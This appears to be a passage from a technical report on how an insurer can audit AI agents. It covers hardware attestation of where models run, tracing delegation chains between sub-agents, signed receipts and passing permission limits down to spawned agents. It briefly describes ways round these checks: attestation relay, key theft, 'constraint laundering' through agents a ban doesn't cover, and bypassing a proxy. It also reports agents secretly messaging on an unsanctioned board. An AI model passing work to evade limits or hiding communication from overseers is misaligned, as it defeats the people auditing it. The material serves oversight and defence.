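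In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives told him the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. A few weeks later, NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence compulsory, which suggests that at least some form of tracking is practical.

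By early December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. Either location tracking or inventory monitoring would satisfy this version of the act.

The insurer might benefit indirectly if its inference provider rents GPUs from a German neocloud, because the neocloud may soon have location records it could share with the auditor. But the American authorities mainly want to know whether a chip has reached a country such as China, so they might not care about a chip that moved from Frankfurt to Dublin. The records also wouldn't show which chip handled a particular call.

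## Tying an attested machine to a known data centre

A hardware attestation doesn't show which building a machine is in, so an inference provider could run the sub-agents' model on a server in its own office and still pass every check. Its staff would then have the physical access they need to steal the signing key.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes how anyone can download the firmware Google publishes for starting its confidential virtual machines and run it on a suitable Intel server in a basement. When the essay appeared, the resulting attestation looked exactly like one from a Google data centre.

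Rezabek and colleagues also describe relay attacks, in which someone combines valid attestations from different machines to make it look as if the software ran in a trusted place. Their paper, first posted in October 2025, proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which adds a second signed statement backed by the data centre's owner.

### Combining two signed statements

The second statement comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the server. Like a TDX processor, it has a set of registers that hold hashes of the software the machine starts, and it can sign their contents. A certificate shows who vouches for the chip's signing key. DCEA requires the cloud company to issue this certificate, so it also shows whose machine the chip is in.

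One server can host many virtual machines, so cloud companies give each one a virtual TPM, a program that does the job of a TPM chip. The software that runs the server can read everything in a virtual TPM, so customers shouldn't store secrets there.

Suppose the inference provider runs the model in an Intel TDX virtual machine on rented cloud hardware. The check has four steps.

1. The insurer's verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce.
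2. The virtual TPM signs the nonce together with its record of how the virtual machine started.
3. The virtual machine calculates a binding value and includes it in the quote that Intel's hardware signs:

binding value = SHA-384(virtual TPM's public key, followed by the nonce)

4. The verifier checks both signatures and both copies of the nonce. It then confirms that the binding value matches the key behind the TPM's statement, that the boot measurements agree, and that the TPM's certificate comes from the cloud company.

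The two systems group their measurements differently. For example, one Intel register covers the operating system's kernel and start-up settings, while a TPM spreads them over four. To compare them, the software replays the log of start-up events and calculates what each register should contain.

The certificate identifies the machine, and the binding value links its virtual TPM to the Intel quote. Matching measurements alone wouldn't identify the machine, because two servers running the same software produce the same values. The link between the TPM and the quote becomes ambiguous if the cloud company accidentally copies a virtual machine along with its TPM key, since two machines then share an identity. Rezabek and colleagues suggest a public list of keys so verifiers can spot duplicates.

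### Managed virtual machines and rented servers

An inference provider can rent either a virtual machine that the cloud company manages or a whole physical server (bare metal) on which it installs its own software. The choice changes whom the insurer has to trust.

| | Managed virtual machine | Bare metal |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the software underneath the virtual machine | The cloud company | The inference provider |
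| What protects the virtual TPM's key | The cloud company's own procedures | The server's physical TPM |
| What the insurer trusts the cloud company to do | Protect the building, issue honest certificates and run the virtual TPM properly | Protect the building and issue honest certificates |
| What the insurer trusts the inference provider to do with that software | Nothing, because the provider doesn't control it | Nothing, if the measurements match approved software |

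On bare metal, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology measures the server's software, including the virtual TPM, and records the result in the physical TPM. The physical TPM releases the virtual TPM's key only if those measurements match the approved ones, so an inference provider that installs altered software loses the use of the key. The insurer also needs to know what the approved software does, so Rezabek and colleagues want it to be open source.

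Bare metal therefore gives the insurer stronger evidence, but few companies offer it in the necessary form. Of the five cloud companies in the paper's comparison, only Google supported both settings. Microsoft supported managed virtual machines, and Amazon didn't offer TDX.

### The prototype and the proof

Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype for bare metal on Google Cloud and timed each main operation 500 times. A virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to produce its statement, TDX on Google Cloud took 0.05 seconds to produce a quote, and the comparison took 0.2 seconds. They estimated the total at roughly 0.6 seconds by adding these times rather than timing a complete run.

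That total is for a managed virtual machine. The physical TPM took 0.55 seconds, and a TDX quote on a local bare-metal server took 1.1 seconds, so the bare-metal total would be nearly 1.9 seconds if the steps ran one after another. Either delay is acceptable when an agent opens a connection. If the insurer repeated the faster check for all 600,000 sub-agent calls, it would add 100 hours of waiting.

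The paper also includes a formal proof that if a verifier accepts the combined evidence, the virtual machine and the TPM's statement came from the same physical machine, even if an attacker controlled all the software underneath. The proof argues that DCEA is indistinguishable from an imaginary TEE that can always prove it is in the cloud. One step uses a technique that is only a conjecture in the underlying mathematical framework, so the result isn't completely settled. The proof also assumes genuine chips, honest certificates and no physical tampering. It defines "location" as a machine that the cloud company has certified rather than a geographic location.

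AMD's current TEE doesn't fit the design because it measures a virtual machine only at launch. It has no equivalent of Intel's registers for software that loads later, so the verifier would have nothing to compare with most of the TPM's record. Microsoft's cloud has a similar problem even on Intel processors. It runs its own software layer between the hardware and the customer's virtual machine, so the two sets of measurements cover different programs. Arm has designed suitable registers, but Rezabek and colleagues knew of no commercially available hardware that included them.

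### Whether the certificates show the country

A successful DCEA check might show that a machine belongs to Google, but Google has data centres on several continents, and the insurer needs to know whether the machine is in Germany.

Virtual TPM certificates often include a region, but Rezabek and colleagues treat this as a privacy problem because a customer may not want to reveal where its machines are. They suggest comparing the two statements inside the virtual machine and releasing only a yes or no. Alternatively, a zero-knowledge proof could show that the certificate came from an approved cloud company without revealing which one. Both methods would hide information the insurer needs, so the insurer's contract should require the full certificate or a proof that also covers the region. In their own speed tests, Rezabek and colleagues identified their hardware's region, Canada, "based on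 public IP".

Google now lets customers check an attested machine's region. According to Google's customer guide, *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, the certificate behind every TDX quote contains a number that identifies the physical machine. The customer looks up that number in Google's public registry. If the machine is Google's, the registry returns its region or zone and the time when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates.

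Google also puts a hash in the quote itself, calculated from the customer's project number, the virtual machine's number and its zone. An auditor can ask the inference provider for those three values, recalculate the hash and compare it with the one in the quote. This ties the quote to one virtual machine in one customer's account.

The registry makes a stolen key less useful. If the inference provider extracted a key from a server in its own office, the certificate would contain that server's number, and the lookup would fail. Flashbots, a blockchain research company where several of DCEA's designers work, has added the lookup to its verification software.

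For the insurer, the registry should return europe-west3, Google's region in Frankfurt, or europe-west10, its region in Berlin. The auditor should save a dated copy of the record, because Google can change the registry. The record may also be out of date. The one in Google's guide dates from 17 February 2026, so an auditor who looked it up in November would have to trust Google to have updated it if the machine had moved. The guide demonstrates the check on a small machine without a GPU, so the insurer should confirm that the check works on machines that can run its model.

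The region is still Google's own claim. If the machine can also answer signed timing messages, a short enough round trip from Frankfurt would confirm the region without Google's records.

### Intel's ownership endorsements

Google's registry covers only Google's machines. Intel has proposed a method that any hosting company could use, called a Platform Ownership Endorsement. A company signs a statement that a machine with a particular number belongs to a named owner, and the verifier checks that the same number appears in the machine's quote.

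These endorsements wouldn't show the insurer which country the machine is in. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a working draft from Intel, allows an endorsement to include only one fact about the machine, its owner's name, preferably as an internet domain. If one company owned servers in Frankfurt and Dublin, the endorsements for both would name the same owner. The signer may also be a different company from the owner, so the auditor should read both names.

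An endorsement can also remain valid after the facts it describes have changed. Intel's software makes endorsements valid for five years by default, although the draft recommends shorter periods. The format has no way to cancel an individual endorsement early. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) warns that a dishonest data centre operator could take an endorsed machine out of the building. The machine would keep passing until the endorsement expired or the owner updated its inventory. A factory reset would give the machine a new number and make the old endorsement useless, but someone planning to misuse the machine would have no reason to reset it.

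The endorsement doesn't cover the software underneath the virtual machine either, which DCEA can check on bare metal. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach think the simpler endorsement may be enough when contracts bind all the companies involved, as they would in the insurer's case. The insurer would still need another source for the region.

### A registry that outsiders check

The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a registry of machines that people other than the owner have checked. According to zkVerify (2025), a member of the alliance, the registry is public and links hardware IDs to the facilities where the machines run. It covers both AMD and Intel TEEs. Members check machines through audits, visits and attestations. Several members must sign each entry, and nobody can delete earlier entries.

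An entry of this kind could help the insurer more than an ownership endorsement, because a verified facility has an address. But zkVerify was promoting a project it had joined, so the insurer should look at the evidence behind the particular entry. It would need to know who visited, how they matched the number in the registry to the physical server, and when they went, because the server could have been moved after the visit.

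### Satellite receivers attached to a TPM

An older approach gets a server's position from satellites instead of the data centre's owner. Abbas and Aslam designed it for stored data and built a prototype with OpenStack, open-source software for running a cloud. When a server starts, it gets coordinates from a satellite-positioning receiver and converts them into the name of a city or country. It then adds the name to a TPM register, alongside the measurements of its software.

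The customer uploads encrypted data and gives the decryption key to an independent attestation server. That server checks the machine's software and location, then encrypts the key so that the machine's TPM can recover it only while the TPM's registers hold the approved values. If somebody moves the machine to another country and restarts it, the location no longer matches and the TPM does not release the key. DCEA and Google's registry let a customer detect a wrong location, whereas this design would also prevent the machine from reading the data there.

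Its weakness is that a TPM can't detect its own location. It records whatever value the server's software supplies, so the reliability of that value depends on the path from the receiver to the chip. Abbas and Aslam allow for a receiver on the same circuit board, one on the data centre's roof, or a central database that servers query when they start. With the database, the location is again just the operator's claim. With a rooftop receiver, someone could leave it in Germany and run the server elsewhere over a long connection. A receiver on the board would be harder to separate from the server, but satellite signals are weak indoors and an attacker can imitate them.

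Rezabek and colleagues reject such designs because they need extra hardware and may not be precise enough. Low precision would hardly matter to an insurer that only needs to distinguish Germany from Ireland. The extra hardware is a bigger obstacle because a cloud company would have to install it in its servers or data centres. Interest in the idea continues, and a June 2025 draft for the IETF, the internet standards body, combines TPM attestation with geolocation services to control which machines can reach sensitive data.

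### When a cloud company's reputation is enough

DCEA, Google's registry and Intel's endorsements all rely on the data centre's owner not to attack its own machines. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from an attack. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, similarly argues that "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business", as quoted in the essay by Ritual's engineer.

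This argument is convincing for the fraud the insurer is most worried about. If an inference provider wanted to save part of a €678 quarterly bill by running a compressed model, a large cloud company would have no reason to help it forge attestations. The argument is weaker when the attacker wants the claimants' medical records or doesn't bear the cost.

An employee might take a bribe, for instance. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says TEE.fail, one of the published key-stealing attacks, takes about 15 minutes. The guards, cameras and access controls at a large data centre make such an attack difficult, but the insurer is then relying on them as well as on the cloud company's reputation. It can look for these controls in the company's SOC 2 report.

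Reputation also offers little protection against an act that the company must keep secret. The essay cites national security letters, which let American authorities demand records and forbid the company to tell its customer. It counts more than 11,000 of them in 2023. A customer therefore can't assume it would hear about everything a cloud company does under legal pressure. The figure doesn't show that cloud companies attack their own machines, because a demand for records isn't an order to tamper with a server.

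DCEA assumes that the cloud company is a disinterested third party. This assumption is weakest when the inference provider owns the data centre, because the provider would be certifying itself. A small GPU rental company may also have less reputation to lose than Google. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that an independent authority could certify such machines, using tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion sensors. Without something like that, the insurer's auditor would have to inspect the building.

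## Tracing work through agents that start other agents

An auditor may know which model and machine answered a sub-agent's call without knowing why the sub-agent was running. To judge whether the call was authorised, the auditor has to follow the delegation chain from the call back to the person responsible for it.

### How an ordinary log loses the chain

Suppose Ms Weber, a claims handler at the insurer, asks the parent agent to process a claim for a broken wrist. The parent agent starts the medical sub-agent, which reads a file from the insurer's document store. The store logs the time, the account name "claims-agent", the file number and the result, "allowed".

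That entry is correct, and the account had permission to read the file. But all the insurer's agents use the same account, so the entry doesn't show which agent made the request, who started that agent, which claim it was working on, or that Weber had asked for the work. If the file is a psychiatric report from an old claim, the auditor can't tell whether the sub-agent opened the wrong file, the parent agent asked for the wrong one, or another handler's claim required it.

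*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. It finds that few documented deployments can reliably trace each consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards.

Companies also report trouble tracing what their agents do. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025. Of these, 28% said they could reliably trace agents' actions "to a human or system" in all their environments, 46% could in only some, 9% couldn't at all, and 16% were unsure.

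The 28% includes organisations that could trace actions only to another system, so the share that could always trace actions to a person may be lower. Respondents rated their own organisations, and Strata, an identity-software company with an interest in a worrying result, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Still, 45% said they had end-to-end tracing of agent sessions, so a fair number of organisations had tracing software but couldn't trace everything.

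Shared accounts are a likely reason. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey report *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists them among the most common ways for agents to log in, along with passwords and fixed API keys. In a separate survey, 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 2026).

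### One delegated task in the IETF draft

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that everyone involved in a task keep records that an auditor can later join. Their architecture is an individual draft, dated 7 September 2026, with no formal standing at the IETF. It expires in March 2027 unless they update it, and they call its field names placeholders. Weber's request would produce the records they propose.

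1. Weber asks the parent agent to process the claim. The software she uses writes an interaction record, int-1, of what she asked for.
2. The parent agent looks up the policy and writes an action record, act-2. The policy database writes a service record of the request it received.
3. The parent agent starts the medical sub-agent and writes a delegation record, del-3.
4. The sub-agent reads a medical report and writes an action record, act-4. The document store writes its own service record.
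5. The sub-agent needs a specialist's report that it has no permission to read, and Weber approves the request. An authorisation transition record, auth-5, gives the old permissions, the new ones and Weber's name.

The draft is unclear about who writes action records. In one passage the agent writes them, and in another they are written where a tool call takes effect. The insurer should collect both, because a difference between the agent's records and the document store's would be a useful finding.

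An audit context is a set of identifiers that accompanies every request and links the records. It contains an identifier for the whole task, the acting agent's name, the person it acts for, the delegation chain so far, and references to the preceding event and the current permissions. Programs could pass it on in web request headers or inside an access token, the signed credential an agent presents to a service. Existing tracing standards already pass a task identifier between programs, but Kühlewind and Birkholz would have to extend them to cover identity, delegation and permissions.

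Adapted to Weber's claim, the draft's sample delegation record has nine fields.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| event_id | del-3 | This record's own identifier |
| trace_id | claim-4711 | The task, which all related records share |
| parent_id | act-2 | The event that led to this one |
| timestamp | 17 November 2026, 10:01 UTC | When the parent agent delegated the work |
| type | delegation | The kind of record |
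| delegator | parent-agent | Who gave the authority |
| delegatee | medical-sub-agent | Who received it |
| scope | medical_report.read | What the sub-agent may do |
| constraints | Expires at 10:30 UTC | Limits on using that authority |

This record doesn't name Weber, so the auditor has to go from del-3 to act-2 and then to int-1 to find the name. If act-2 were missing, the auditor could still find the right claim through the shared trace_id, but couldn't be sure which of Weber's requests had led to the delegation. The draft allows records to name the person an agent acts for, and the insurer should require this in delegation records.

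The chain in the audit context is only a list of names, so a faulty agent could pass on an incorrect list. The draft therefore keeps a cryptographic version in the access token, and the auditor should check that the two versions match.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want an independent auditing service to sign the records and register the important ones in a transparency log. They also describe a simpler arrangement in which each agent keeps its own store and sends copies of its records to the agents it works with, over the connection they already use. The insurer and the vendor would then hold copies of each other's records. This would make it harder for either company to change its account later, but each would still store records about its own agent.

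### Measuring how much of the chain survives

*Auditable Agents* defines two measures of how well an auditor can trace responsibility. For each action that matters under the organisation's policies, the auditor lists the true chain, from whoever carried out the action back to the person who started the work. The recovered chain is the part that the auditor can establish from the records without a gap, starting from whoever carried out the action.

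Attribution Completeness (AC) = actions with a fully recovered chain ÷ all relevant actions

Attribution Chain Depth (ACD) = total length of the recovered chains ÷ all relevant actions

Suppose the agents take six actions on a claim, but nobody recorded what started the medical sub-agent or the vendor's sub-agent. The vendor did record that its sub-agent started a helper.

| Action | True chain | True length | Recovered length |
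|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the policy | Parent agent, Weber | 2 | 2 |
| Propose a payment | Parent agent, Weber | 2 | 2 |
| Check exclusions | Policy sub-agent, parent agent, Weber | 3 | 3 |
| Read a medical report | Medical sub-agent, parent agent, Weber | 3 | 1 |
| Request a cost estimate | Vendor's sub-agent, parent agent, Weber | 3 | 1 |
| E-mail a clinic | Vendor's helper, vendor's sub-agent, parent agent, Weber | 4 | 2 |

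The auditor can recover three of the six chains completely, so AC is 3/6, or 0.5. ACD is (2 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 2)/6, or about 1.83. The true chains average 2.83 links, so the records are missing an average of one link per action. A log that named Weber next to the medical report but left out the parent agent wouldn't raise either score, because the chain would still have a gap.

In this example, the first record to add is probably a delegation record from the parent agent to the vendor's sub-agent, because it would complete the chains for both the cost estimate and the e-mail. AC would rise to 5/6, or about 0.83, and ACD to 2.5.

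Both measures require a full list of actions, which an auditor may not have. If the e-mail to the clinic had left no trace, an auditor who counted only logged actions would calculate an AC of 3/5, or 0.6, although the true figure would still be 0.5. A high score from a single log may therefore mean only that the log omits the actions hardest to trace.

*Auditable Agents* scans six open-source agent projects for security flaws, on the reasoning that insecure software is unlikely to keep trustworthy records, but it doesn't report AC or ACD for any real system. The scanner reported 617 findings and rated 269 critical. The true number of flaws may be much lower, since only 134 findings were in the highest confidence tier. In a scan of another project, OpenClaw, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms.

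They also tested Aegis, their program for checking each tool call before it runs and signing a record of it. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible next to the seconds a model may take to respond. But it recorded only the session and the agent that made the call, not the full chain of agents behind the call, so even this fairly thorough log could score badly on AC.

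The insurer has little to compare its 0.5 with. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of records from an agent's run.

### Why records go missing

If a log has no entry for an action, either the action didn't happen or nobody recorded it. *Auditable Agents* suggests marking the start and end of each phase of an agent's work. An auditor who found a start without an end would at least know that something is missing, perhaps because the sub-agent crashed.

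A sub-agent that never logs leaves no markers, so the auditor depends on the records of the services the sub-agent called. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't help if a service refuses to keep those records. If no surviving evidence contains the missing detail, nobody can recover it later. Signing an editable log doesn't show what the log contained before it was signed.

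The vendor's sub-agent may keep good records that the insurer can't see. The insurer knows what task it delegated and what answer came back, but it can connect these to the vendor's records only if the vendor's software keeps the audit context and passes it to every agent it starts. The contract should require this and give the insurer a right to obtain the records.

If the insurer passes on the context, the vendor could also learn from the identifiers roughly how large the insurer's workflow is and who took part earlier. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain at the company boundary with a code that only the insurer's audit store can translate. This would keep Weber's name from the vendor, but an auditor would need both companies' records to rebuild the chain.

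Agents can also influence one another without any delegation. For instance, one sub-agent might save a note in a shared folder that another reads and acts on. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board during the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

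Such exchanges can happen without an attack. *Auditable Agents* cites research in which an agent serving several people took one person's information from shared storage and applied it to another person. At the insurer, a note about one claimant could affect a decision about another. The insurer should therefore log which agents write and read each item in shared storage. The auditor may then have to trace a network of influences instead of a single chain.

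### Finding sub-agents that nobody recorded

Many organisations don't have a reliable list of the agents they run. In the survey that Strata commissioned, only 21% kept a real-time register, and another Cloud Security Alliance survey found unknown agents at 82% of enterprises.

An auditor can look for unrecorded sub-agents by comparing delegation records with the logs other systems keep when an agent runs. A sub-agent normally needs a credential, a process (a running program) on some machine, and model calls. The insurer's credential service, operating systems and network proxy can log these without relying on what the agents report.

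The auditor should match delegation records to credentials run by run, because equal totals can hide errors. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 delegation records and issued 1,000 credentials, but only 990 pairs match. Ten credentials have no record of who delegated the work, and ten recorded sub-agents either never ran or used a credential meant for another agent.

| Delegation record | Credential | Process | Model calls | What the auditor should suspect |
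|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing unusual |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Someone started a sub-agent without recording it |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | The sub-agent used another agent's credential |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The sub-agent ran on an unmonitored machine, or someone copied its credential |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The sub-agent stopped early, or reached a model by a route that avoids the proxy |

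These gaps are leads to investigate, since a faulty logging system could produce any of them. Some agent software runs sub-agents inside the parent's process, so the operating system never records a separate start. The auditor can then trace those sub-agents only through credentials and model calls.

The comparison works only if each sub-agent run has its own credential, preferably one that expires when the task ends. In the Strata survey, 44% of respondents used or planned to use static API keys for their agents. If all the insurer's agents shared one static key, the auditor could count the model calls but couldn't tell how many agents had made them.

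The insurer has no process records for the vendor's sub-agent and sees its model calls only if they go through the insurer's proxy. The insurer can still compare its delegation records with the credentials it issued to the vendor and the requests that reached its own databases.

### Receipts signed by the receiving service

A service that receives an agent's request can sign a receipt for it, much as the AEX receipts described earlier cover model calls. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol for this called Sello. For example, if the medical sub-agent asks an outside service for the usual cost of treating a broken wrist, that service can sign a receipt for the request.

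1. The insurer gives the sub-agent a signed access token that contains the insurer's public encryption key.
2. The service checks the token's signature and either answers the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and the answer, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the insurer can read it, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a public transparency log.
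5. The insurer searches the log for the hash of the token, checks the service's signature and decrypts the receipt.

The sub-agent can't redirect the receipt to someone else, because changing the encryption key would invalidate the token's signature. It can't forge a receipt either. The service also writes a receipt when it refuses a request, so the auditor can see what the sub-agent tried to do as well as what it did.

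Someone who steals a service's signing key could sign false receipts and backdate them to before the theft. Sello therefore relies on when the log added each receipt. It rejects receipts added after the service cancelled the key and keeps the older ones. A false receipt that the thief published before the cancellation would still pass.

Receipts require little computing time or storage. On a laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28. Each receipt takes up 467 bytes, and Figuera estimates that an owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. These times exclude sending the receipt to a public log, which a service could do after answering the agent.

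Receipts still don't give the auditor a complete account of what a sub-agent did. When a sub-agent changes a file on its own machine, there is no receipt, because no outside service takes part. A service that colludes with the agent's operator can sign a false receipt. The log's operator could also return ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten would pass every check. To guard against withheld receipts, the insurer could download the whole log, or have services send receipts to several logs and search them all.

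The bigger obstacle is adoption. Figuera, an independent researcher, writes that no services had adopted Sello in 2026 and that services have little incentive to adopt it. The insurer could start with its own document store and policy database, which it can change without anyone else's agreement, and then ask for receipts when it renews contracts with outside services.

A receipt also identifies the access token but not the delegation chain. If the parent agent shared its token with three sub-agents, all four agents' receipts would have the same reference. The insurer should issue a separate token for each sub-agent run and put the token's hash in the delegation record. An auditor could then trace each receipt to its sub-agent and on to Weber. But if the vendor's sub-agent used the vendor's own token, the service would encrypt the receipt for the vendor, and the insurer couldn't read it.

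### What the final text can reveal

Sometimes only the agents' final text survives, for example because an employee copied it into an e-mail. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents implicit execution tracing, a method for working out which agent wrote each part.

The agents have to prepare for this when they write. Each has a secret key, which slightly raises the scores of some possible next tokens and lowers those of others. The pattern changes with the preceding tokens, and a reader wouldn't notice it. The auditor has a register of all the keys and calculates how well each agent's pattern fits a short stretch of text:

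score for an agent = average of its pattern's values for the tokens in the stretch

If a stretch of text scores 0.02 with the parent agent's key, 0.31 with the medical sub-agent's and −0.04 with the vendor's, the medical sub-agent probably wrote it. The auditor moves through the document and marks a boundary wherever the scores indicate a change of author.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. At those rates, it would misassign about 40 to 55 tokens in a 300-token text. Two general-purpose language models, given only the text, assigned less than a third of the tokens correctly. Nian and colleagues also tested two older watermarking methods, which likewise hide a pattern in the text. The better one was only about 2 to 7 percentage points behind the new method in each setting.

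The method is much less reliable for assigning blame. Nian and colleagues took transcripts of failed tasks, removed the agents' names and asked which agent had caused the failure. The answer was correct in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases with the hidden patterns, compared with 0% to 4.2% without them. Even with the patterns, an insurer that relied on the answer would blame the wrong agent about three times out of four.

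Even perfect results would show only who wrote which words and the order of the passages. They wouldn't show who started the medical sub-agent, which files it read or whether Weber approved. If the text ends with a passage by the vendor's sub-agent, the agent that wrote the passage before it may not have delegated the work.

The method also requires every agent to take part. The vendor would have to use a key and register it with the auditor. The developer of the parent agent's closed-weight model would probably have to be the one to add the pattern, because the method changes how the model chooses tokens. Heavy rewriting also gradually removes the pattern. In the insurer's case, the parent agent turns the sub-agents' findings into a single proposal, so the final text might carry only the parent's pattern even if the medical sub-agent made the mistake.

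## Testing whether limits carried over to spawned agents

A complete delegation chain shows who asked for a sub-agent's work, but not whether the sub-agent kept to the limits on that request. The insurer's ban on sending medical records outside the company, for example, must apply to the parent agent, its sub-agents and any helpers they start. The auditor therefore has to work out what each agent may do, then test whether the systems around it block everything else.

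### Which limits should pass down

A sub-agent should have a permission only if everyone above it in the chain has it too. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a working paper on enforcing rules while agents run, writes this as an intersection (∩), meaning the permissions that several lists have in common:

authority at depth k = person's authority ∩ first agent's authority ∩ … ∩ kth agent's authority

The parent agent is at depth one, its sub-agents are at depth two, and any helpers they start are at depth three. Each added agent can remove permissions but never add any. If the agents' permission lists have nothing in common, the work has to stop.

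Some limits aren't lists of permissions, so the rule takes a slightly different form for each kind.

| Limit | Parent agent's setting | Sub-agent's own setting | What should apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and data | Read policies and medical reports | Read medical reports and bank details | Read medical reports |
| Models | A and B | B and C | B |
| Inference providers | 1, 2 and 3 | 2, 3 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
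| Region | Germany | European Union | Germany |
| Spending | €2 | €5 | €2, shared with the parent's other sub-agents |
| Lifetime | Until 10:30 | Until 11:00 | Until 10:30 |
| Human approval | Before payments | Before e-mails to outsiders | Before both |

Three sub-agents could each stay within the €2 limit and still spend €6 between them, so the insurer needs one spending counter for the whole task.

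A sub-agent may also lack the information to apply a limit. Suppose agents are allowed to read only the current claimant's reports, and a medical sub-agent gives a helper a file number without a name. Besanson proposes making the check at the deepest point in the chain where the information is still available. The medical sub-agent would therefore check the name before passing on the file number.

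### How a shared account breaks the rule

Suppose Ms Weber's claim passes through three levels of agents. The vendor has given its helper broader permissions than it needs.

| Level | Own permissions | Authority under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weber | Read treatment codes, read medical reports, e-mail clinics, approve payments | All four |
| Parent agent (depth one) | Read treatment codes, read medical reports, e-mail clinics | All three |
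| Vendor's sub-agent (depth two) | Read treatment codes, e-mail clinics | Both |
| Vendor's helper (depth three) | Read medical reports, e-mail clinics | E-mail clinics |

The helper is not allowed to read medical reports, because the agent that started it is not. But suppose the insurer let the vendor's agents use its shared account, "claims-agent", to look up treatment codes. If the helper requests a medical report through that account, the document store sends the file because "claims-agent" is allowed to read reports. The helper could then e-mail it to a clinic.

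The store checked the account's permissions when it should have checked the chain's, so no one had to break in. Besanson also describes "constraint laundering", in which an agent gets around a ban by passing the work to an agent the ban doesn't cover.

### What credentials can enforce

The document store can apply the rule only if the request includes enough information about the chain. Several methods build on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to a service.

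With OAuth token exchange, the parent agent presents Weber's access token to the authorisation server and asks for a new one that covers only medical reports. The new token can name Weber as the person the work is for, and its "act" field can name the agent doing the work. If the medical sub-agent later exchanges this token on behalf of a helper, "act" can name the helper and list the sub-agent as an earlier actor.

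In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard treats the list of earlier actors as informational only and doesn't define how to preserve or validate the chain. A document store could therefore follow the standard and ignore the sub-agent in the middle. They propose six ways to carry the chain, some of which disclose only part of it. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing specifications don't represent relationships between actors consistently across different kinds of token, so an auditor may have to reconcile several formats.

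Transaction tokens cover a single request as it moves between a company's services. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a draft for the IETF, describes a signed token that contains the user's identity, the purpose of the request and details that must stay the same throughout. For Weber's claim, those details could be the action "read" and the claim number. The tokens should last minutes at most, and the draft's example token lasts six.

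A transaction token is valid only within one trust domain, a group of systems under common security rules, so the insurer's token wouldn't work at the vendor. In the draft's basic flow, every service also receives the same token, so permissions don't narrow as work passes from one service to the next. In *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, Raut (2026) proposes replacing the token each time work passes to another agent, while keeping the original user and actor fixed.

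A workload identity is a credential for a running program. It lets the document store distinguish the medical sub-agent from the parent agent without a shared password, but it doesn't show whose claim the sub-agent is working on. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a credential for the delegated task.

Even a good combination covers only some of the limits.

| Limit | Can the credential for a tool enforce it? | What else the insurer needs |
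|---|---|---|
| Tools and data | Yes, if the service checks the particular action and file | Permissions as narrow as "medical reports for claim 4711" |
| Lifetime | Yes, through an expiry time | A way to cancel the credential if the task ends early |
| Human approval | Yes, if the service demands proof of it | A record of what the person approved |
| Spending | For one transaction | A shared counter for the total |
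| Models and providers | No | A separate gateway key for each sub-agent, with its own list |
| Region | No | A region setting on the model service, and evidence that it works |

Limits on models, providers and regions are hard to carry over because the credential controls access to the tool, while the model call goes somewhere else. The medical sub-agent uses its token to fetch a report from the document store, then sends the text to the gateway with a different credential, usually an API key. The insurer could write "Germany only" into the token, but that wouldn't restrict the model call, which goes to the gateway without the token. The insurer has to set the limit again at the gateway and force the sub-agent's traffic through its own proxy so that the sub-agent can't bypass the gateway.

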